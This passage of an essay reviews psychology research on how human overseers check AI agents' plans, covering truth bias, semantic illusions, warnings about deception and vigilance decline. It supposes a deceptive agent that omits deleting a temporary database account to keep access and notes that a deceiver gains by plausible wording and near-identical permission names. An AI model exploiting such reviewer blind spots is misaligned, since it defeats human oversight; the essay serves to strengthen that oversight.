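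Since this check is automatic, telling people to use it may not help much. In another of the experiments, some students tried to remember whether statements were valid, while others tried to remember only the statements. The first group was no better at judging the statements later. But the students already had firm beliefs about all of the statements, so extra effort could do little to improve their judgments.

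Richter and colleagues say their results limit the scope of Gilbert's model but don't refute it. They expect the model to hold where readers have little relevant knowledge, such as when lay people read medical information. An overseer probably has little relevant knowledge about much of an AI agent's plan. An overseer can use general knowledge to reject "deleting the backup makes recovery easier", but can't judge "account 114 has read-only access" from memory any more easily than a sentence about a twyrin.

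### Plausible falsehoods

Some statements are neither obviously false nor meaningless, and a reader can't confirm them but finds them more or less believable. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (2019), Vorms, Harris and Hahn repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. When the claims were plausible, people mistook more false ones for true than true ones for false. When the claims were implausible, the pattern reversed. Gilbert's model predicts that errors should run towards belief in both cases, and the full study, which they published with Topf in 2022, presents the result as a challenge to his account.

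The reversal is the weaker half of the result. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, note that it was only a trend in the 2022 study. They ran a similar experiment with 328 people, without any interruption, using claims such as "Dubai is the city with the most skyscrapers" (plausible but false) and "In France, you can marry a dead person" (implausible but true). Plausibility had an overall effect on the measure Vorms and colleagues had used, but not on the one Ford and Nadarevic had chosen in advance. The reversal for implausible claims was again only a trend.

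Ford and Nadarevic also used a statistical model to separate remembering whether a claim was true from guessing. Most of the plausibility effect came from guessing. People who had forgotten what they had learned about a claim tended to guess that it was true if it sounded plausible and false if it didn't. An overseer who can't remember whether step 4 was correct will probably guess the same way, and a competent deceiver will make step 4 sound plausible.

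Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, had earlier used the same kind of model to test Gilbert's account. Their 208 participants read claims about invented products, most of which carried a badge marking them as true or false. Participants remembered both kinds of badge equally well. This contradicts Gilbert's account, in which the mind marks only falsehoods, so people should remember "false" better than "true". Half the participants had learned beforehand that most of the claims were false. This warning didn't noticeably change how well they remembered the badges. But when they recognised a claim and had to guess its badge, they guessed "true" 26% of the time, compared with 66% for participants who expected mostly true claims.

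In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in criterion than in sensitivity. If plan review works similarly, an overseer who expects deception may doubt more of the steps they can't remember checking, without getting better at remembering which ones failed.

Nadarevic and Bell didn't interrupt their participants, so their study can't show the effects of interruption. But they cite earlier experiments in which mental load weakened memory for "true" labels, whereas Gilbert would expect it to weaken memory for "false" ones. They also suggest that the Hopi sentences may have been misleading because learning that a monishna is a star tells you what the word means, while learning that it isn't a star tells you almost nothing, so people have little reason to remember it.

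Gilbert's view still has defenders. The philosophy paper *Belief* argues that information accepted under load acts as a real belief because people later use it as a premise. The prison recommendations are hard to dismiss as evidence for this, since the busy readers weren't taking a memory test when they chose longer prison terms.

On balance, the evidence is against the claim that people must believe everything they understand. But an overseer faces much the same risk whether or not the claim is true. A busy reader without relevant knowledge may accept a false step at first and never correct it, or may forget the correction and guess that the step is true because it sounded plausible.

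### Vigilance about the text and about its author

In the 2010 paper *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Because people depend heavily on communication and others can easily mislead them, communicating would not stay worthwhile without some protection. These mechanisms assess both what someone says and how far to trust the person saying it. On this account, a listener can understand a claim without accepting it.

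Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's authors, later reviewed the evidence on gullibility. Ford and Nadarevic cite his review for the view that people are less gullible than others tend to think. Mayo's review, *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation*, similarly describes ways people spontaneously reject false information.

Checking a text while reading it seems to conflict with truth-default theory, in which deception seldom comes to mind. The two are easier to reconcile if checking a claim is separate from wondering whether its author is honest. A reader can reject "soft soap is edible" without forming any view about whoever wrote it.

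Readers seem to check the content of a text more reliably than its source. Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, review experiments by Sparks and Rapp in which people read interviews with someone described as either honest or dishonest. The description made little difference to how they read unless the researchers asked them to judge how likely a character was to behave in a certain way. This somewhat resembles the thought-listing studies, in which people seldom mentioned honesty unprompted.

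Other studies found that information about the source affects readers even without such a request. In a study by Foy and colleagues, readers took longer over a claim that there were wolves in the yard if the speaker was on drugs than if the speaker was sober. Wertgen and Richter's own experiments varied the speaker's expertise instead of honesty. Readers slowed down more over a false claim, such as "the Atlantic is the biggest ocean", when the speaker was credible, presumably because an expert's mistake is more surprising. If so, an overseer who thinks of AI agents as generally error-prone may be less surprised by a false step and less likely to ask why it is there.

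Distrust may also change which ideas come to mind. Richter and colleagues describe an experiment by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein in which people learned to associate certain faces with false messages. After seeing one of those faces, they responded faster to a word such as "full" when it came just after its opposite, "hollow", than when it came after a word of similar meaning. A distrustful reader may therefore think more readily of ways a statement could be wrong. The experiment measured quick responses to single words, so it doesn't show whether this helps over a 30-step plan.

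### Errors that readers miss although they know better

Knowledge helps readers catch errors only if they use it. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two", even though they know that Noah took them. Psychologists call such failures semantic illusions. In the original study, 80% of participants missed the error and later correctly named Noah. The researchers had warned participants that some questions would have something wrong with them, and had given an example.

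How often readers miss errors depends on the questions and the procedure. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes a study in which Duke University students who knew the right answer still missed the error in 41% of distorted questions. The article calls this failure knowledge neglect. One question wrongly attributed the Mona Lisa to Michelangelo. Paying people for correct answers seems to reduce such misses only slightly.

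Reading more carefully helps somewhat. In an article for The Conversation, the psychologist Lisa Fazio describes a task fairly similar to reviewing a plan, in which people read stories one sentence at a time and decided whether each sentence contained an error. They caught about 30% of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%. The errors in these studies were factual slips, though, and an overseer who checks a step against a record isn't relying on memory alone. *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people caught more errors when errors were more common, so overseers may miss more deceptive steps if such steps are rare.

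The Moses illusion need not contradict the experiments on fast rejection, because the wrong name is close in meaning to the right one. *The Moses illusion* explains the error by dividing the reader's checking into two passes. The reader first roughly compares the sentence with what they know, and inspects it closely only if they notice a possible mismatch. Moses passes the first check because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God involving water. The illusion disappears when Nixon replaces Moses.

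Shared names can have a similar effect. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes a question about Louis Armstrong's famous line when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept the question as valid, although they know he was a jazz musician. Permissions and accounts often have names that differ by one word. Writing "billing administrator" where the task calls for "billing viewer" is much more like confusing the two Armstrongs than like putting Nixon on the ark, and a deceptive author would have good reason to choose such errors.

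An error can affect readers even when they don't notice it. Wertgen and Richter cite work by Williams and colleagues in which semantic illusions disrupted reading even when people didn't detect them. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler (2025) reports three experiments that call for revising the common view that people who answer wrongly are insensitive to their error. An overseer who feels a slight hesitation at a step might therefore benefit from rereading it, although these findings don't show that people can learn to act on that feeling.

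Overseers may also miss contradictions within a plan. Richter and colleagues cite studies in which readers noticed that two parts of a text were inconsistent if the earlier part was still active in memory. If step 4 promises read-only access, an overseer might easily notice that step 5 breaks the promise. By step 22, the overseer may no longer have that promise in mind, or may never have taken it in because their mind had wandered.

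### Why a missing step seldom raises doubt

All of these checks start from something the text states or implies. If a plan leaves out a step, there may be no sentence that conflicts with what the reader knows. The experiments above tested false statements and inconsistencies, not missing steps in plans, so what follows is an inference from how checking seems to work.

Suppose an agent has the job of moving customer records to a new database, and submits this plan:

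1. Create a temporary account that can read the old database and write to the new one.
2. Use that account to copy the customer records.
3. Check that both databases hold the same number of records.
4. Point the application at the new database.
5. Report that the move is complete.

The plan has no step for deleting the temporary account, so anyone with its password, including the agent, could keep reading and changing customer records after the job is done. If the author left that step out to keep the access, the plan is deceptive, even if every sentence in it is true.

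An overseer who checks each step against what they know finds nothing wrong. Moving data often requires a special account, comparing the number of records is sensible, and the application does have to switch databases. The overseer also knows that someone should delete a temporary account afterwards, but no step contradicts this. If step 5 had been "Leave the temporary account active", it would have conflicted with what the overseer knows, and they would have had a good chance of noticing.

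The word "temporary" may even lead the overseer to supply the missing step. Readers routinely fill in what a text leaves unsaid. Richter and colleagues describe a study by Singer in which people read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and that the fire grew hotter. They were then quicker to answer whether water extinguishes fire, which suggests that they had recalled this unstated fact to connect the two sentences. Similarly, an overseer may understand "temporary account" as one that the agent will delete, and later remember the plan as saying so.

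Singer's result also shows that readers can notice some gaps, because they test whether one sentence follows from another. If the plan had left out step 1, step 2 would refer to an account the plan had never introduced, and many readers would notice. But no later step depends on deleting the account. Later steps also don't depend on many other precautions, such as making a backup, recording a change or telling the people it affects. A plan can leave these out and still read smoothly, so the omissions that matter most for safety may be among the hardest to notice.

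To notice that the deletion is missing, the overseer has to remember, without a prompt, what a complete plan would contain. People often fail to use what they know about Noah even with the wrong name in front of them, so they will probably do worse when there is no wrong word to notice. Experience could make up for some of this. Someone who has read dozens of database plans that all ended by deleting the account may notice when one doesn't. An overseer who sees a different kind of task in every plan has no such pattern to rely on.

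## What a warning changes in the first judgements

An overseer who has no reason to look for a missing step in a plan may start looking if warned that the plan's author could be hiding something. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied such warnings by leading some people to expect deception and then checking how well they judge lies and truths. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) reviewed this work in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* and found that suspicion consistently made people less inclined to believe. The results are mixed on whether it also made them more accurate.

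### Experiments that told people to expect deception

McCornack and Levine (1990), in *When lovers become leery*, studied 107 unmarried couples. Earlier researchers had found no significant link between suspicion and accuracy in detecting deception, which McCornack and Levine blamed on poor methods. They expected moderate suspicion to improve accuracy substantially, and its effect to depend on how suspicious a person generally was. Both the suspicion they aroused and people's general suspiciousness affected accuracy. Under some conditions, arousing suspicion made people substantially better at detecting a partner's deception.

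Levine, then a graduate student, was more struck that even the people in the high-suspicion group were still truth-biased. The warning had only weakened their tendency to believe. He traces the beginnings of truth-default theory to this result.

In *The Effects of Cognitive Capacity and Suspicion on Truth Bias*, Millar and Millar (1997) combined a warning with mental load. Their 107 participants watched people describe pictures, either truthfully or deceptively. Half the participants had first heard a short text meant to make them suspicious. All participants did arithmetic during half of the presentations, and after each one they judged whether the speaker was really describing the picture. Millar and Millar expected people with little suspicion to be more truth-biased when they were busy, and the results partly supported this. Gilbert's account of belief leads to a similar expectation,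 since rejecting a statement takes effort that a busy person may not have to spare.

In a later experiment, published in 2011, Levine and Rachel Kim induced one of three levels of suspicion in 91 participants, who then judged videotaped interviews in which people denied having cheated.

Experiments like these are short. The typical one in Bond and DePaulo's review gave each judge about 14 minutes of material. An overseer with 40 plans to read would still be on the second plan by then. The results therefore describe how people judge soon after a warning. They don't show whether anyone would still be suspicious at the 35th plan.

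### An optimal level or opposing effects

McCornack and Levine's hypothesis implies that accuracy should be highest at a moderate level of suspicion, because people with too little suspicion miss lies they could have caught and people with too much mistake many truths for lies. The rival opposing-effects hypothesis is that every increase in suspicion makes people catch more lies but also doubt more truths. If the gains and losses are about equal, overall accuracy stays about the same at every level of suspicion.

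Kim and Levine compared the two, and their results fitted opposing effects better. Levine says his understanding of the 1990 experiment had already changed about a decade after it, when Hee Sun Park came up with the veracity effect. He now thinks that suspicion raises accuracy on lies and lowers it on truths, that these changes average out, and that accuracy on truths stays higher.

Stel and colleagues list three studies in which suspicion had little or no effect on accuracy, and one in which it reduced accuracy among experts but not novices. Millar and Millar found the pattern expected if suspicion has opposing effects. But a 1999 experiment by Levine, Park and McCornack fits neither hypothesis neatly, because suspicion improved accuracy on lies while accuracy on truths was highest at a moderate level of suspicion.

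Stel and colleagues point out that some of the studies that found no effect may be evidence of two opposing effects. If researchers report only overall accuracy, a rise in accuracy on lies and an equal fall in accuracy on truths will look like no change.

### A worked example

Bond and DePaulo's averages show how this can happen. Their judges called 47% of lies (H) and 39% of truths (F) lies, which gives:

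d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.075 + 0.279 ≈ 0.20

c = −½[z(0.47) + z(0.39)] = −½(−0.075 − 0.279) ≈ 0.18

This d′ is slightly lower than the meta-analysis's 0.24, presumably because 0.24 is an average of d′ values from separate experiments, whereas this one is calculated from the average percentages.

Suppose a warning removes the judges' slight lean towards belief, so that c falls to zero, but leaves d′ unchanged. The new rates follow from turning the two formulas around:

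H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ, the inverse of z, turns a distance on the bell curve back into a proportion. With d′ at 0.20 and c at zero, H is Φ(0.10), or 54%, and F is Φ(−0.10), or 46%. The warned judge catches 7 more of every 100 lies but also wrongly doubts 7 more of every 100 truths. A stronger warning could push c below zero, making the judge lean towards disbelief.

| Judge | c | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Accuracy if half the items are lies | Accuracy if 2 in 40 are lies |
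| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not warned | 0.18 | 47% | 39% | 54% | 60% |
| Warned | 0 | 54% | 46% | 54% | 54% |
| Strongly warned | −0.18 | 61% | 53% | 54% | 48% |

The last row is more hypothetical than the rest of the example, because Levine has never managed to make his own participants lean towards disbelief.

When half the items are lies, accuracy stays at 54% throughout. The optimal level of suspicion is a c of zero, but moving there from 0.18 improves accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no experiment with about 100 participants could detect. The optimum matters more for people who can tell lies from truths. For a reader with a d′ of 2, lowering c from 0.8 to zero would raise accuracy from 77% to 84%.

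McCornack and Levine's participants judged their own partners, which might help to explain why that experiment found a benefit and Kim and Levine's didn't. People know a good deal about their partners and may have more information to use than people watching a taped interview, so the right amount of suspicion could help them more. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

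For an overseer, the equal gain in accuracy on lies and loss on truths is misleading, because honest plans far outnumber deceptive ones. If 2 of the day's 40 plans are deceptive, moving c from 0.18 to zero catches an extra 0.14 deceptive plans a day and flags an extra 2.6 honest ones, or about 19 honest plans for each deceptive one. If clearing an honest plan takes ten minutes, each extra deceptive plan caught requires about three hours of work. That work is worthwhile if the deceptive plan would have handed over control of the company's accounts, but not if it would have done little harm.

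### Evidence that a warning can improve detection

One study suggests that a warning can change d′, which the example assumes stays the same. In *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments* (2015), participants judged some videos before the researchers warned them about deception and some afterwards. The share of truths they believed rose from 73.3% to 78.1%, and the share of lies they believed fell from 67.5% to 63.2%. Their overall tendency to believe didn't change significantly.

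Those percentages imply that d′ rose from about 0.17 to 0.44, while c hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.56. This is nearly the opposite of the worked example. Practice could account for some of the improvement if the participants had become used to the task before they judged with a warning. Even after the warning, they believed nearly two thirds of the lies. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a warning always shifts the criterion.

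Bond and DePaulo report a d of roughly 0.40 for the accuracy of ordinary judges. This is close to the d′ of 0.44 and about twice the d′ in the worked example, but d and d′ measure different things. Bond and DePaulo's d compares the average judge's advantage over guessing with how much judges differ from one another. The average judge is 4 points above chance, so a d of 0.40 implies that judges' scores typically vary by about 10 points.

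By contrast, d′ compares lies with truths, in units of how much the evidence varies from one message to the next. A longer test would reduce the effect of luck on judges' scores and bring them closer together, which would raise d without anyone becoming better at recognising a lie. An organisation that wants to know how many deceptive plans its overseers will catch therefore needs d′ and c.

### Whether distrust can push accuracy below chance

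Stel and colleagues found that distrust made people rate truth-tellers as more deceptive than liars. This is worse than a warning having opposing effects on judgements of lies and truths, which would be fairly harmless when the two are equally common.

The researchers in one study didn't warn anyone. In their first experiment, 93 students watched eight videos, each about 90 seconds long, in which an experimenter questioned people about a possible theft of $100. Half of the people questioned were lying. The students had to either narrow their eyes or open them wide while watching, supposedly because the researchers were interested in the effects of an extra task. A small pilot study had suggested that people trust faces less when they squint at them.

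The students then rated how deceptive each person seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with wide eyes rated liars 4.22 on average and truth-tellers 3.27, so they could tell the two apart. Those who squinted rated truth-tellers as more deceptive than liars, at 4.15 compared with 3.27.

In the second experiment, 54 students each watched a one-minute silent clip. Students who squinted rated truth-tellers at 5.31 and liars at 3.19, while those who widened their eyes or had no instruction about them showed no reliable difference. Stel and colleagues also asked students for their reasons and counted how often they relied on false signs of lying, such as blinking or looking away. They concluded that distrust makes people think more deliberately, which leads them to use their mistaken beliefs about how liars behave.

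Levine agrees that distrust makes people worse at recognising truths, but he doesn't think false signs can explain these results. Blinking has little to do with lying, so a judge who relied entirely on blinking should do about as well as someone guessing. To do much worse, the judge would need a sign that reliably pointed the wrong way. Levine also objects that the experiments used very few speakers. Some people look honest when they lie, and others look shifty when they tell the truth. With only a handful of clips, a few such people can produce striking results that disappear with different clips.

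In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) answer that Levine compares their work on distrust with studies of suspicion. All their participants knew that they would be judging truthfulness, so all of them were somewhat suspicious, and squinting added distrust. Stel and van Dijk also say that one of their false signs, hand movement, does run opposite to how liars behave. People expect liars to move their hands more, but liars move them less, and 27.8% of participants mentioned this sign.

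The distinction between suspicion and distrust is useful, but the argument about hands is weak. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, a large review of signs of lying, Hartwig and Bond (2011) found a correlation of only −0.01 between hand gestures and actual lying. The correlation for arm movements was stronger, at −0.19, but came from just three studies with 52 speakers. False signs also explained only part of the result, since the effect of distrust shrank by only about a fifth when Stel and colleagues controlled for them.

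Levine's point about the speakers doesn't settle the matter either. In the first experiment, both groups watched the same eight videos, and the group with wide eyes judged them well, so unusual speakers can't by themselves explain why the other group was wrong more often than right. The two sides also disagree about a 2005 study of Levine's. He cites it as showing that training people to look for the wrong signs doesn't push them below chance, while Stel and van Dijk cite it as an example of accuracy below chance.

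The first experiment's overall ratings also don't suggest that squinting made students more distrustful. Both groups gave an average deception rating of about 3.7, though more distrustful students would be expected to give higher ratings. Squinting students also rated the liars as *less* deceptive than the other students did, which is hard to explain by distrust. The second experiment did show more distrust overall, but it divided 54 students among six combinations of instruction and speaker, leaving about nine in each.

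A reversal this large needs to be replicated with many more speakers before anyone should expect it in overseers. The experiments also provide little evidence about adversarial instructions, which, unlike squinting, give people a reason to doubt and perhaps something to look for.

### Why suspicion adds little when the signs are weak

Hartwig and Bond asked why people are so bad at detecting lies. Judges might rely on the wrong signs, in which case an organisation could correct its overseers' beliefs. Or the signs might be so weak that even a perfectly informed judge would struggle.

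They separated these explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people make judgements from uncertain signs. It breaks accuracy into three parts:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgements × matching

The first part is how well a statistical formula can predict whether someone is lying from their behaviour. The second is how well a formula can predict from the same behaviour whether judges will think the person is lying. Matching is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high when judges rely on the signs that really do go with lying. All the parts, and accuracy itself, are correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Hartwig and Bond's estimates were:

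0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Judges rely on roughly the right signs, with a matching of 0.93. Hartwig and Bond inferred this figure from the other three and had to assume that the two formulas' errors are unrelated. If the errors are related as strongly as they are in other fields, the matching would be between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still high. The weakest part is how much behaviour reveals, since even judges who used the signs perfectly would reach an accuracy of only 0.36.

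Signs tend to predict the right answer better in other fields, such as medical diagnosis, with an average correlation of 0.80 across 249 studies. If signs of lying were that good, the same people's judgements would correlate with the truth at 0.80 × 0.63 × 0.93, or about 0.47. So better evidence would help people more than better use of the evidence they have.

This also counts against Stel and colleagues' explanation. When researchers ask people how they recognise liars, looking away is the most common answer in 51 of 58 countries. But eye contact correlated only weakly (−0.15) with whom people actually judged to be lying. Appearing incompetent mattered far more. People don't seem to know what they base their judgements on, so the squinting students may not have acted on the reasons they gave.

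People do give the signs too much weight. Hartwig and Bond compared 57 signs and found that, on average, they were nearly three times as strongly related to judgements of lying as to lying itself. Plausibility had a correlation of −0.47 with seeming deceptive, meaning that people tend to believe plausible accounts, but only −0.11 with being deceptive. A reader who responds to a warning by asking whether the plan sounds right is using a sign that already influences readers much more than it should.

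Telling readers to look for signs in the wording may not help, because they often don't know which signs to look for. In *I Told You So!* (2026), participants correctly identified only 2 of 10 features of speech and writing that help to reveal lies, but 5 of 7 features that don't. Participants in an earlier version of the study identified 6 of the 10 useful features, so beliefs about them vary a lot between groups.

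### When a warning could do more

If Levine is right that deliberate thought helps when people have facts to check, the experiments may understate how much a warning could help an overseer. The participants mostly had nothing to look up, so suspicion could make them more willing to accuse but couldn't lead them to more evidence.

If a warning leads an overseer to look up what the billing role allows, they gain evidence that an unwarned reader wouldn't have had, and d′ can rise. If it only makes them read the phrase "assign the billing role" more closely, c may fall, but d′ will probably stay the same.

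The size of the benefit also depends on how well the reader can tell deceptive plans from honest ones once they look. Suppose two readers both start with a c of 0.8 and a warning brings them both to zero:

| Reader | Deceptive plans flagged | Honest plans flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges by wording alone (d′ = 0.2) | 24% → 54% | 18% → 46% |
| Checks the facts (d′ = 2) | 58% → 84% | 4% → 16% |

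In this invented example, after a warning, the reader who judges by wording catches 30 more of every 100 deceptive plans but also flags 28 more of every 100 honest ones. The reader who checks the facts catches 26 more deceptive plans and flags only 12 more honest ones. The example illustrates why an organisation should give overseers access to records before telling them to be suspicious, or at least at the same time.

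The experiments may also understate the effect of a warning because asking participants to judge honesty had already ended the truth-default, even for those who weren't warned. Levine's favourite example of what happens when nobody asks is a research assistant who poses as another participant in an experiment. Real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the deception is close to zero, rather than 54%. For an overseer who has only ever checked plans for mistakes, a first warning could therefore make much more difference than the 7 points in the worked example. Testing this would require comparing warned overseers with overseers who review plans as usual, without being asked about honesty.

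Some evidence comes from written claims, though it concerns misinformation rather than an author's plans. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023) tested short interventions that prepare people for misleading claims. One of these, which focused on accuracy, made people slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It made no meaningful difference to how they judged true statements or false statements on the other side. So it didn't make people doubt everything, an effect other recent studies of inoculation had found.

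How an organisation words its warning could matter too. Stel and colleagues cite work on negotiation by Marwan Sinaceur, in which suspicious people were more willing than distrustful people to look for information about someone's motives. A distrustful person has already decided, so has less reason to check. If this carries over to plan review, "the author may have misdescribed what this permission allows, so look it up" should work better than "the author is trying to deceive you". The first wording leaves the question open and gives the overseer a way to answer it.

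## How attention declines with time on task

A warning can only help with the steps that an overseer pays attention to, which may be nearly all of them in the first plan of the day but far fewer by the 35th. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, compares this to checking spelling, where a mistake is easy to spot in one sentence but harder to spot in a long text. Psychologists began to measure this decline, called the vigilance decrement, during the Second World War, and they still disagree about what exactly declines.

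### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He sat people alone in front of a plain white surface, on which a six-inch pointer moved round like a clock hand, making one small jump every second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. The pointer made 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about 1% of its 1,200 moves. An overseer reviewing 40 plans of 30 steps each takes a whole day to read 1,200 steps.

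In Mackworth's two-hour clock test, people did best in the first half-hour. The share of double jumps they caught then fell by about 10 percent, and after that it declined more slowly. In *Perception and Communication*, the psychologist Broadbent (1958) reports that Mackworth found the same early drop with a simulated radar screen and with a listening task. Air force records of submarine detections showed a similar pattern, so the decline wasn't limited to the clock test.

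Mackworth then varied the conditions to see what would prevent the decline:

| Change | Result over the watch |
| --- | --- |
| Half an hour of rest after each half-hour of watching | No decline |
| A telephone call after an hour, asking for a better performance | Full recovery, which faded after another half-hour |
| A loudspeaker message after each double jump, saying whether the person had caught it | No decline |
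| An advance instruction to be especially alert at a certain time | The usual decline |
| Benzedrine, a stimulant | No decline |
| Inert tablets | The usual decline |

The advance instruction is the closest of these to an adversarial instruction. People in that group watched both the clock and a second display, on which an aircraft would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert while it was there and to expect more double jumps. They did no better than people without the instruction.

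The telephone call also came after an hour and asked for more effort, yet it worked. One difference is that the call reached people when they needed to improve, whereas the danger-zone group had to remember an old instruction and act on it by themselves. It's also possible that the call worked because it interrupted people, whatever the caller said. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), describes it as a salient interruption.

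In the danger-zone experiment, the second display may have taken attention away from the clock. Shalev reports that merely waiting for the telephone call made people worse overall. The danger-zone instruction could therefore have done some good that the extra display cancelled out. Even so, an adversarial instruction that an overseer reads at nine o'clock and has to apply at three is much more like the danger-zone warning than the call.

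Broadbent also describes two later experiments that are somewhat relevant to how organisations set up reviews. Fraser noticed that people didn't show the usual decline when he stayed in the room, and a direct comparison confirmed that an experimenter's presence sharply improved performance. Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews had people press one key for every ordinary jump and another for every double jump, so that they were always doing something. Their performance still declined, which is discouraging for any system that makes overseers tick off each step to prove they have read it.

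### A stricter criterion or lost sensitivity

Mackworth mainly measured how many double jumps people caught. That number could fall because people became worse at telling double jumps from ordinary ones (lower sensitivity, d′) or because they wanted more evidence before pressing the key (a higher criterion, c). False alarms help to separate the two, because they should become rarer if people grow stricter and more common if people lose sensitivity. The difference matters to an organisation because instructions can change the criterion more easily than sensitivity.

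In 1963 two pairs of researchers used signal detection theory to test whether people become less sensitive to signals (a lower d′) or stricter about reporting them (a higher criterion), and they got opposite answers. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people become stricter, although Klein and Feltmate point out that detections hadn't fallen in Broadbent and Gregory's data. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that moved steadily and occasionally paused, and they found that d′ fell, even when people had to choose between alternatives, which removes the effect of the criterion. Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965, with flashes of light every 3.5 seconds, and again saw no sign of a fall in d′.

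Further experiments gave mixed results on whether d′ falls over time. In a 1970 review, Swets and Kristofferson listed more than ten studies in which d′ held steady, and several in which it fell. Swets later went through about 30 further studies and concluded that people nearly always become stricter over time. When d′ did fall reliably, it fell by about 20%.

Raja Parasuraman thought that whether d′ fell depended on the task. He distinguished simultaneous tasks, in which people can see everything they need to compare, from successive tasks, in which they compare what they see with a standard in memory. In the studies he reviewed, d′ fell only in successive tasks with fast events, and not in all of those. He then tested this with sounds. In the simultaneous version, people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. In the successive version, they listened for a slightly louder tone in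 a series of tones. Over 45 minutes, people became stricter about what they reported in both versions, at both 15 and 30 sounds a minute, but their d′ fell only in the successive version at the faster rate.

An overseer compares most steps with something in memory, such as what the task requires, but reads only two or three steps a minute. If Parasuraman's classification applies to plans, the overseer should become more reluctant to flag steps as the day goes on, but no worse at judging them.

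A meta-analysis by See and colleagues in 1995 cast doubt on this account. It covered 42 studies with 138 conditions, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. The mean effect was 0.71, with each effect calculated as the fall in sensitivity divided by a measure of how much scores varied for other reasons. For fast successive tasks with simple sights or sounds, where Parasuraman would expect a loss, the mean effect was 0.72. But it was 0.91 for slow simultaneous tasks, where he would expect no loss, though only seven conditions were of that kind.

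See and colleagues also separated tasks with simple sights and sounds from tasks with symbols, such as digits. A slow successive task with symbols is the combination most like reading a plan. Its mean effect was 0.78, but that figure comes from only three conditions, so the meta-analysis provides very little evidence about tasks like plan review.

### How a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity

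In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks comes from the way researchers calculate it. These tasks tend to be short and easy, so people make hardly any false alarms. If people become stricter about what they report as a target, their hits fall but their false alarms can't fall much further. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) agree in *Beyond detection rate* that researchers then can't tell stricter judgement from lost sensitivity.

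Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. A watcher has a true d′ of 3 throughout, but c rises from 1 to 1.5. The hit rate falls from 69% to 50%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. If each half of the test has 100 non-targets, the watcher may well make no false alarms in either half. Since z has no finite value at zero, the researchers replace zero with a small figure, say 1%:

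Early d′ = z(0.69) − z(0.01) = 0.50 + 2.33 = 2.83

Late d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.01) = 0 + 2.33 = 2.33

The watcher seems to have lost half a unit of sensitivity and has really lost none.

Thomson and colleagues backed the argument with an experiment in which people watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words were all names of ordinary objects. For the second group, some were names of creatures without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers calculated sensitivity from all the words, it fell in both groups. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the creatures without four legs, people in the second group had become stricter about responding but no less sensitive.

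Fraulini and colleagues replied that the argument had theoretical, methodological and procedural problems. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the older literature. That complaint seems fair, since a shortage of false alarms can't explain Jane Mackworth and Taylor's results, for example, where most conditions produced plenty of false alarms. But such a shortage is a serious problem for the short tasks that many researchers now use, and it would also affect an organisation that measured its own overseers with a few dozen plans a day.

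### Lapses

Jerison and Pickett had suggested another possibility in 1963. People might sometimes stop attending to the display because they look away, doze off or think about something else. During that time they make neither hits nor false alarms, so in the usual calculation they appear to have a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity. The imaginary overseer who approved half the plans without taking them in showed this pattern, despite judging the other half as well as an alert reader would.

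To distinguish lapses of attention from stricter judgment and lost sensitivity, researchers vary the signal's strength and plot how often people report it at each strength. If people have become stricter, the whole curve shifts towards stronger signals. If they have lost sensitivity, the curve becomes flatter. If their attention lapses, they miss even some obvious signals, so the curve levels off below 100%.

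In plan review, an overseer who is still attentive but now needs stronger evidence before objecting may let a vague phrase pass, but will still stop a step that copies customers' passwords to an unknown server. An overseer whose attention has lapsed may approve both.

McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found all three changes, namely stricter judgement, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Román-Caballero and colleagues applied it to a large set of existing data in which sensitivity had seemed to fall, and found evidence of lapses instead. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, studies since 2021 have confirmed only the stricter judgement and the lapses. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a new study by McCarley and colleagues that found changes in bias, lapses and guessing but, unlike the 2021 study, not in sensitivity.

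Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in some tasks, and they would like someone to redo the classification of tasks with methods that avoid these errors. This is sensible, particularly for fast and difficult tasks. For slower tasks, the evidence now favours lapses and a stricter criterion.

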